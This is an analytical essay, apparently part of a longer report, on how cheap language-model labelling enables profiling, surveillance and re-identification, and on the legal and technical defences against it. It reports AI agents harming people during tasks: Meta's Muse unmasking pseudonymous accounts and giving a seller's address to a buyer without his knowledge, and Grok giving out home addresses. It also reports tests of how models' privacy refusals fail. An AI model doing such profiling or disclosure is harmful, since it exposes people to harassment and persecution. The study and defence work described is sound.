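Zignal probably doesn't use a language model to read all 8 billion posts a day. Labelling them with GPT-6 Luna, at $45 per million short posts, would cost $360,000 a day, or $131 million a year. ICE pays Zignal an average of $1.14 million a year. Even if Zignal spreads its costs across many customers, it must be using something much cheaper for most posts, such as keyword filters or small classifiers. It could still use a language model on the few posts that these select. Mass monitoring of this kind doesn't need language models, although they could make it better at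 recognising sarcasm or veiled references.

The Amivero contract relies more on people. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) draws on contract data and investigations by larger newspapers. ICE asked for real-time monitoring of nine platforms, with daily summaries of negative references to the agency. It wanted contractors to rate posts as positive, neutral or negative and to track a user's emotions and topics over weeks or months. A language model could do these ordinary annotation tasks cheaply.

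But the contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff, and ICE's privacy assessment describes keyword searches. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, ICE is paying up to $91 an hour. At the 120 posts an hour assumed earlier, they could read 10.8 million posts in three years, which Luna could label for about $490. The staff also write reports, and they may well use models that don't appear in the published documents. Still, ICE was willing to pay people to do this work, so cheap models can't be the reason it began.

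Cheap text labelling could matter more for how many people ICE can examine. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reports that an ICE centre in the state investigated referrals of 4.6 million people in the 2023 fiscal year. beSpacific's *ICE is building a social media panopticon* describes a later plan to have 12 contractors there and 16 in California search for people online, if necessary through their relatives, friends and co-workers. If those 28 contractors split 4.6 million cases over a year, each case would get about 44 seconds of working time. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warns that automated tools allow monitoring "on a scale that was never possible with human review alone".

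Greene's arithmetic is right, but the centre was already handling millions of referrals before ICE asked for these contractors, which suggests that it relied heavily on databases. Language models would let it also use what people write about themselves and each other.

The evidence of harm is better here than in the cases involving China. YAC News reports that agents from the office in charge of the Amivero contract have tracked critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found the office's contractors compile dossiers on people they flag, including Social Security numbers and workplaces when the contractors can find them. A civil rights lawyer who has represented several of these people said that none of the posts she had seen came close to a true threat. The monitoring has also led to a First Amendment lawsuit (Krištopaitytė,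 2026, *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*).

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, denies conducting mass surveillance or trying to suppress free speech. It says its officers face coordinated violence and that death threats against them have risen by 8,000%, but it refused to give the annual number behind that percentage. The rise could be from one threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100, and these would justify very different amounts of monitoring.

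None of this shows that a language model picked out the critics. The contractors could have found them by searching for ICE's name, since people who criticise an agency in public usually mention it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over a military contract made domestic surveillance with language models a public issue in 2026. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that Anthropic was willing to let the United States use Claude to help fight wars, but not to spy on Americans en masse or kill without human control. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use. When the company refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

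The Pentagon's demand has a reasonable defence. Legislators and courts decide what the military may do, and they answer to the public in ways that a software company doesn't. But requiring only that the military obey the law would still allow a lot of surveillance, because collecting public posts and buying brokers' records are often legal. So the two sides could agree that the Pentagon must obey the law and still disagree about whether Claude may read a million people's posts.

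The courts have reached opposite conclusions about the risk label. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the government's measures "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order permanently blocks the measures, but the Pentagon can still choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

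On 25 September, in a separate suit, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The court found "ample support" for the label, though one judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

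The dispute shows that a leading developer considered mass surveillance with Claude likely enough to risk a large contract over, and that the Pentagon would not accept a contract that ruled it out. It doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned such surveillance, as is sometimes claimed, because a customer may object to a restriction on principle or to keep its options open.

### Consumer assistants

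Private individuals have had access to similar tools since Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026. Muse can send emails, book trips and buy things for its user. It can also search posts on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta does not let outside developers do freely.

Antipov describes a two-day test in which journalists asked Muse to find members of groups including undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, Iranian dissidents, ICE agents, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request. It sometimes added a person's full name or employer from the web. It also connected several pseudonymous accounts to one owner and named a person whose identity news outlets had withheld for fear of persecution. Muse sometimes refused requests because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but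 inconsistently.

Meta's rules forbid using its AI services for surveillance or to violate privacy. The journalists were testing the product, so their results show what Muse could do for an intruder but don't document any harm. The number of accounts also doesn't show how many of the people belonged to the group, and when a trait is rare, most of the people listed might not have it. A person wrongly listed as an undocumented immigrant could still face harassment or be reported to the authorities.

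Muse nevertheless removes one of the main remaining obstacles, which is getting the text. Its users don't have to collect posts, because Meta already has them and the agent searches them. An intruder also needs no technical skill. Both changes help a mildly curious neighbour or former partner more than they help a government.

Other early reports about Muse involve its own users. *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes how Muse inferred where a user's family lived from an Amazon shipping address. Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse's memory may hold facts about users' friends and relatives who have never used it.

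*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a man in Toronto who let Muse sell his computer keyboard. Muse agreed on a sale and gave the buyer the man's home address without his knowledge, and the buyer turned up outside his house late at night. Muse disclosed an address it had been given and did not investigate anyone, so this could have happened even if using models to read text were expensive.

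EPIC, an American privacy organisation, discusses a case in which the chatbot Grok gave out people's home addresses, apparently taken from data brokers. Four other chatbots refused a request for someone's address, at least at first. A broker would have sold the same address for a few dollars, so Grok mainly saved its users a small payment and a little effort.

### Journalists, amateurs and companies

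People also use AI to identify strangers for reasons that many would approve of. In an essay for *The Washington Post*, James Harkin, director of the Centre for Investigative Journalism in London, describes how a journalist traced Daniela Klette, a Red Army Faction member who had been in hiding for decades. The journalist used AI software to compare a photograph from her wanted notice with pictures online, and it kept finding a woman in Berlin's capoeira scene. German police announced Klette's arrest in February 2024.

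Most of Harkin's examples depend on matching faces, and the targets were people whom others had sought for years, so the examples are poor evidence about cheap text labelling. They do show that amateurs have joined these searches, including one who built his own AI tool and claims to have identified the Zodiac Killer, an American serial murderer. Amateurs may name the wrong person, and they rarely have an editor who could stop them from publishing the name.

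Commercial use is harder to document. The clearest example is the company mentioned earlier that sells AI agents to ICE for skip tracing. Firms that check job applicants or sell people searches have an obvious use for the $3 profiles that Chen and colleagues produced, but they have little reason to reveal which models they use or how often those models are wrong. Misuse also goes unreported when rejected applicants never learn about it.

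There are also few documented cases of stalkers using a language model to read a victim's writing. Such cases could be hard to detect, because a stalker may need to find the victim only once and the victim may never learn how it was done.

### Cases that nobody reports

Most of what is known about this misuse comes from the companies that run the models, because they can monitor what their customers ask. Their reports cover only part of the misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that a growing number of the actors it has disrupted appeared to use several models, so each company may see only a fragment of an operation.

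Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider. Such models were good enough for the tests by Raz and Dubniczky and their colleagues, so a careful criminal could use them too. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent people who were careless or needed the strongest models.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how common misuse is. Suppose half of all misuse takes place on monitored services, providers detect a tenth of that half, and they publish a fifth of what they detect. The public would then hear of one case in a hundred. If providers got better at detection, the number of known cases could double without any increase in misuse.

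Providers also choose which cases to publish. Constellation Research says Anthropic's openness is winning it credibility with business customers. Such a company has more reason to describe dramatic attacks it stopped than to describe a customer who labelled a million strangers' posts without breaking its rules. That customer might never appear in a threat report, because labelling posts is a normal use of the product.

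### Was low cost the deciding factor?

No known case shows that cheap labelling made the intrusion practical. Published reports rarely include an operation's cost, the number of people it examined or the number harmed. Without these figures, it's impossible to tell whether an intruder would have given up if he had needed to pay human readers.

*OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, summarises OpenAI's 2025 assessment as finding that most bad actors were adding AI to their old methods to move faster. One of OpenAI's examples is a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient. The network was already running scams, and the model at most made them more profitable.

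Google's findings are more consistent with cost having an effect. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers were becoming more productive at reconnaissance, the stage when they study their targets. Three months later, the group described a shift towards using models on an industrial scale. Lower costs are one likely reason, but better models and easier tools would also produce such a shift. And most of these attackers want to break into computer systems rather than learn about people's lives.

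More convincing evidence would be an operation that would have been unprofitable with human readers. One example would be thousands of $100 blackmail demands, each mentioning a different secret from the victim's files. In the earlier ransom example, human readers would have cost more than $100 per victim, so the blackmailer would have lost money even if everyone had paid. The hacker in Anthropic's report, by contrast, asked for at least $75,000.

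## What could raise the cost again

The second half of the fifth premise is that nothing stops the people who want to run such operations. No defence will bring back the wages of human readers, but some could make another part of the work more expensive or make it fail more often. An intruder's cost for each useful result is roughly

(*T* + *R*)/*q* + *A* + *P*.

Platforms can raise *T*, the price of one person's text, and companies that run models can raise *R*, the price of having a model read it. People who remove clues from their posts lower *q*, the share of people about whom the model finds something useful. Legislators mostly work on *P*, the expected penalty, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The remaining variable, *A*, is the cost of acting on a result.

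### Refusals

In 2023, Staab and colleagues measured how often language models from four companies refused to guess personal facts from Reddit profiles. Meta's and OpenAI's models never refused, Anthropic's refused 2.8% of requests and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so they may have come from a filter built for another purpose. Even a 10.7% refusal rate would raise the cost of each result by only 12%.

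Newer models have not been consistently stricter. Ko and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 almost never refused to link records to a person. GPT-5 refused a quarter of requests that combined a named target with places and times, and its success rate on them fell from 90% to 65%. It refused none when the requests named nobody. Ko and colleagues suspect that a name attached to a list of locations looks more like tracking. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), three recent models made 2,862 attempts to identify people from interviews without refusing once.

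Chen and colleagues found that Google's own research agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every request to profile one of the 30 researchers, but the same model refused only 3% of the time inside the agent they had built. They then added an instruction to refuse work that invades privacy, and tested it on four models at four stages of the investigation. The instruction stopped nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage. In the other, it stopped 6.9% of GPT-4o's 510 requests. Models have difficulty refusing subtasks that look harmless on their own.

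### Rules, monitoring and downloaded models

Companies can also forbid a use and close the accounts of customers who persist. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from unmasking pseudonymous people or compiling dossiers on them to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Because the ban depends on the customer's purpose, a journalist may be allowed to make the same request that a stalker may not, and Anthropic may have little besides the request itself to tell them apart.

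OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, depend less on motive. They forbid customers to profile people's private information without authorisation, or to classify individuals by inferring sensitive attributes. An employer who labels applicants as heavy drinkers would break this rule even if he meant no harm. Read literally, the rule might also cover a public-health researcher who labels forum users by illness. Anthropic expressly allows aggregated or anonymised analysis.

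Both companies' rules are partly negotiable for governments, the intruders with the most money. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI reviews national-security and police uses before approving them, and says its principles prohibit using its tools for mass domestic surveillance.

Monitoring customers also intrudes on their privacy. To find a customer who is investigating his former partner, a company has to examine the conversations of customers who are doing nothing wrong. At this scale, software must do most of the reading, and the company can use the same kind of cheap labelling that helps the intruder.

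Downloaded models limit how much safeguards can raise the cost, because nobody monitors these models and no company can close the intruder's account. Suppose a monitored model costs *m* per person, safeguards add *s*, and an equally good downloaded model costs *d*. The intruder pays the smaller of *m* + *s* and *d*, so even strict safeguards cannot raise the cost above *d*.

For labelling text, *d* is already low. In the search of scientists' source files, a downloadable model did almost as well as GPT-5 at a small fraction of the price. Refusals and account closures therefore do little to stop a competent criminal. They are more likely to stop a jealous former partner, who wouldn't know how to set up a model and may give up when an assistant refuses.

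### Removing the clues

The oldest defence for text is to delete the revealing words. Staab and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a commercial Microsoft tool that replaces names, places, dates and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%. The tool would delete "Melbourne" but leave "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with the city.

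The tool worked best on the easiest answers, as a person would have expected. Among the kinds of facts it was meant to hide, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest answers and from 69% to 62% on the hardest. The percentages for the hardest answers correspond to nine and eight correct out of 13, so the difference may be one answer.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, turned the attack into a defence. Their method, *adversarial anonymization*, works in rounds:

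1. A model guesses personal facts about the writer and explains which clues it used.
2. A model receives these guesses and rewrites the passages that led to them, by deleting a clue or making it vaguer.
3. The guessing model tries again, seeing only the new version.
4. The rounds end when it can no longer infer the facts, or after a fixed number of attempts.

In the Melbourne example, the first round might change "hook turn" to "turn". If the model then guessed Australia from a slang word, the second round would replace that word too.

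The researchers tested this on 426 of the Reddit profiles, none longer than 1,000 tokens. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the facts correctly from the original text and 66.3% after the Microsoft tool had processed it. It guessed 45.3% correctly after three rounds of adversarial anonymization and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the text five times without using the guesses, accuracy was about ten points higher than with them.

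The remaining 41.6% includes correct guesses as well as leaks, since some facts are easy to guess with no clue at all. Staab and colleagues mention a writer discussing shades of lipstick, whose sex the model guessed from the topic even after the rewriting had removed every direct sign of it. The rewriting was much better at hiding facts that narrow down who the writer could be. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after the Microsoft tool, though it still got the country right 46% of the time.

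The text loses some of its meaning in the process. Fifty people rated samples, and the researchers converted the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score for preserving meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. The Microsoft tool scored lower, at 0.47, and people found its asterisks hard to read.

Staab and colleagues put the price at under 3.5 cents per comment per round with GPT-4. Five rounds on the forum user's 3,000 comments would have cost up to $525. GPT-6 Luna could do the same work for about $5 if each round uses 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per comment. That is over 200 times what an intruder would pay to have Luna read the comments, but it is unlikely to stop the user.

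The larger burden is her time, because she would have to read 180,000 words to make sure that the new versions still said what she meant. That is the same 15 hours of tedious reading that used to protect her. Rewriting also wouldn't change copies that other people had already made. And even if each comment is safe alone, all 3,000 together may not be. The Reddit test used short profiles, so it doesn't show how well the method would protect ten years of writing.

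### Rewriting against agents that search the web

An agent with a search engine is harder to defend against, because an unusual detail that reveals neither age nor city may still lead it to a web page that names the person. Li, Wen and Li tested several defences on 53 of the interviews Anthropic had published, each of which an earlier attack had linked to a particular person or a small group. They rewrote each interview and had agents try to identify the participant again.

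They also measured how much information the rewriting destroyed by counting how many of 4,758 pairs a model could still recover. Each pair combined a fact about a participant with something the participant had said. The table gives results against GPT-5.4-mini, the most successful of the three attacking models. The last column assumes that each attempt costs 50 cents, the upper limit in Li's original attack.

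| Defence | Identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept | Attacker's cost per identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which removes names and similar identifiers | 40 | 95.6% | $0.66 |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% | $0.80 |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 18 | 87.0% | $1.47 |
| Adversarial anonymization | 12 | 66.3% | $2.21 |
| AURA, best version for content | 7 | 76.1% | $3.79 |
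| Random word changes, weak setting | 10 | 59.3% | $2.65 |
| Random word changes, strong setting | 0 | 0.0% | none identified |

In AURA, the researchers' own method, a model with web search first looks for details peculiar to the interview that could identify someone. AURA then finds the risky passages by adversarial anonymization, blanks them out, and writes several replacements. It chooses the version that reveals least or, if versions tie, the one that loses the least content. Rewriting only the blanks keeps more of the interview.

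The random word changes follow *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about each original word. At the strong setting, the changes kept anyone from identifying the participants but also left nothing useful in the output.

Replacing Presidio with AURA makes each identification almost six times as expensive for the attacker. That is less than the factor of ten that Bankston and Soltani proposed, and $3.79 is still little to pay for a name. But the attacker also fails on 46 of the 53 interviews, so someone trying to identify one particular participant would probably fail.

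The sample is small, so the difference between 7 and 12 identifications could be chance. But AURA also did better than the earlier method against the other two attackers, allowing two identifications by each, compared with 11 and 10. The fall from 53 is harder to interpret, since a repeated attack can fail even on unchanged text. Li and colleagues warn that a stronger future model may find clues that these agents missed. An organisation can test interviews before publishing them, but it can't withdraw the published copies when a better model comes out.

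Rewriting gave much less protection against a chatbot company comparing anonymous conversations with those of its known customers. Pham and colleagues tried rewriting every message in a formal style. They also tried replacing identifiers with neutral labels while removing emoji and catchphrases. Both methods had a negligible effect at most on how many users the company could recognise. Users were probably still recognisable by what they discussed, since a programmer who changes her style, for example, still needs help with the same project.

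People can at least run some of these defences privately. AURA worked about as well with models that anyone can download, so people don't have to send their text to another company first. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to run the whole loop of rewriting a text, guessing facts about its author and judging how much meaning survives.

### Would people know what to remove?

Most people would use such a tool only if they thought a text was risky. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) report that the 240 Americans they surveyed were little better than chance at anticipating what a model could infer. Each participant read four short invented comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025, describe the test more fully). Only one attribute could be inferred from each comment. Participants recognised it 48% of the time, compared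 with 40% for random answers.

They recognised clues to location or relationship status more than 60% of the time, but clues to occupation only 21% of the time. In one comment, a taxi driver gave a clue to his occupation by saying that people respected him more for driving them around after he turned 30.

The researchers then told participants which attribute the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Of their rewrites, 28% worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details from messages to chatbots, succeeded in 12% to 24% of the comments where it detected anything, but its designers had not built it to prevent inference. People would presumably do worse outside a survey, where nobody tells them which fact to hide.

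Most participants reworded the comment and left the clue in place. Replacing "MBA" with "my degree" hid the qualification, but deleting "career-wise" from the same sentence did not. In a sample of 124 rewrites, making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked about 70% of the time, compared with 37% for rewording. The researchers deliberately picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are useful only for comparing strategies.

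These results weaken the argument that people who post in public have accepted the consequences. The forum user knew that strangers could read her complaint about a tram line, but she probably did not know that they could infer her city from it.

### Platforms and publishers

Platforms can charge fees that grow with the size of the operation. In the earlier example of a million people, X's charges raise the cost of getting and reading one person's posts from 4 cents to 30 cents, a 7.5-fold increase and far more than the refusals in 2023 could have added. Limits on the number of posts a customer may retrieve add delay. Both measures hinder someone screening a whole population but barely affect a stalker with one target, who would pay $15 for 3,000 posts.

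Charges for access to posts also affect researchers. Buying the 2.6 million tweets from which Gilardi and colleagues drew their sample would cost $13,000 at half a cent each. A fraud gang may be able to raise that more easily than a doctoral student. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial remedy by requiring very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

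Limiting outsiders' access also leaves the platform itself free to search its users' posts. Muse, for example, can search Facebook and Instagram posts that Meta does not let outside developers search freely. To protect people from bulk searches, a platform would have to apply its limits to its own products too.

Organisations that publish facts about people could make those facts harder to combine. Chen and colleagues suggest removing hidden data from files, getting permission before linking a person's profiles on different sites, and using initials where a full name is unnecessary. Their agent collected 49 PDFs and 49 images. Fifteen of the PDFs revealed their author and the software used, and seven of the images retained hidden details such as the camera model or, in some cases, the location.

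Chen and colleagues did not test how much these measures would help. Some would defeat the purpose of publishing. People who win awards generally want to be named, and a link from a programmer's personal page to her professional profile may get her a job. Other changes would have almost no downside. For example, the hospital newsletter could thank its employee without mentioning that she works weekend nights.

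People have tried to protect their own pages by adding text meant to confuse a model, such as false facts, but this worked at most 0.23% of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests. Asking for removal worked better. The agent found some sources that several volunteers had not known about, and several volunteers used its list of sources to file erasure requests. Publishers then took down the original pages and later copies.

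### Is an inferred fact personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information need not be true or have been supplied by that person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the definition covers opinions and assessments, including an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. A model's guess that a named woman is ill is therefore very likely personal data.

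The court went further in 2022, in a case about Lithuanian officials who had to declare their partners' names. It held that a partner's name can count as specially protected data about sexual orientation, because a reader can deduce the orientation from it. By the same reasoning, an inferred illness should get the stricter protection the law gives health data.

It is less clear when a pseudonymous person is "identifiable". Under the GDPR's preamble, the answer depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including "the costs of and the amount of time required for identification". Posts can therefore fall outside the GDPR because of practical obscurity, when identifying the writer would take too much money or time. If an agent can name a forum user for a few dollars, such posts may now fall within the GDPR without any change to the posts or the law. In November 2025 the European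 Commission proposed an amendment that would make the answer depend more on what the particular holder of the data can do. This would favour companies that hold pseudonymous text and have no realistic way to identify who wrote it.

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data but does not forbid inference as such. A company may process ordinary personal data if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. People acting for purely personal or household purposes are exempt, which may cover a curious neighbour who publishes nothing.

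Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a company that profiled a million people had a 1% chance of a €20 million fine, the expected penalty would be 20 cents per person, five times the 4 cents per person it paid for reading. The expected penalty is close to zero for a criminal whom nobody can find.

A company abroad may also ignore a fine. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million, about a tenth of a cent for each of the more than 30 billion photographs of faces the American firm had collected from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and was not subject to the GDPR.

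### Deletion from data brokers

Under California's privacy law, inferences count as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose such inferences to a consumer who asks, even if it drew them from public sources.

California's Delete Act has let residents send a single deletion request that goes to every registered data broker since January 2026. Since 1 August 2026, it has also required brokers to collect these requests at least every 45 days and act on them. A broker that fails to delete a record faces a fine of $200 a day for each request. Brokers charged 32 cents each for some records of service members, and at that price a broker would have to sell a record 625 times to cover one day's fine.

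The Act restricts data brokers, the cheapest source of someone's address, which limits on language models would not affect. But it protects only Californians who make a request, and it leaves out many public records. A person who investigates someone for his own use is not a broker, so the Act does not cover an agent he uses to find the same address on a public page.

### What governments may buy and keep

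In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past phone locations from a phone company. But American agencies have bought location data from brokers without a warrant, arguing that they don't need one for data anyone can buy. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped much of this. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Montana restricted such purchases by its own agencies in 2025.

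A ban on purchases would raise the price of location histories and other brokered records, but it would do little about posts that an agency can read for free. The Privacy Act of 1974 is more relevant to those posts. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, which include criticising the government. But it exempts records within the scope of authorised law enforcement, and agencies such as ICE will probably rely on that exemption.

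Legislators could narrow that exception, or require a warrant before an agency compiles a dossier from public sources. Like the majority in *Reporters Committee*, the warrant rule would treat a compilation as more sensitive than its parts. But it would slow down investigations of real threats, which often begin with a public post. A compromise could let an officer read a threatening post but require approval before he profiles its author or screens everyone who used similar words.

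### Inference, speech and useful work

The best argument for regulating inference directly is that the alternatives require more of the people at risk than they can do. Wang and Feamster's participants couldn't tell which facts their words revealed, so a law that protects only what people choose to keep secret would not cover what they reveal unknowingly. A right to delete particular posts helps little if other posts contain the same clues.

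Every reader draws inferences about a writer, and most are harmless or useful. A doctor answering questions on a forum may infer that someone is in danger, and a journalist may infer that an anonymously owned company belongs to a minister's brother. A general ban on such inferences would prohibit both, and enforcing it would require examining what people do with text on their own computers.

In the United States, such a ban would also face First Amendment objections. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing what individual doctors prescribed. The majority treated creating and sharing information as speech. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2000 that a right to control information about oneself is largely a right to stop other people from speaking. His objection is stronger against rules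 on publishing true facts than against rules on firing, deporting or defrauding someone because of those facts.

In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who work on law and technology at Oxford, proposed giving people a "right to reasonable inferences" when a conclusion drawn about them is risky for them. An organisation would have to explain why the data and the inference were relevant to its decision, and show that its method was accurate and statistically reliable. A researcher counting illnesses across a forum would have little to justify, because she makes no decisions about individuals.

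The proposal would most affect intruders who currently lose nothing when they make mistakes. American law already does something similar for background reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer who buys one to get the applicant's permission and to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. These duties generally don't apply when he searches the web himself, and a $3 agent makes it easy to search for every applicant.

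If the duties also covered profiles that employers produce with models, applicants could find out about errors and challenge them. Suppose each correct rejection saves an employer $10 and each wrong one costs an average of $30 in complaints and compensation. By the earlier break-even formula, the employer would lose money unless the labels were right at least 75% of the time. The unchecked list in the million-person example was right 8.3% of the time, so an employer with a list like that would have to pay someone to check the labels or stop using them.
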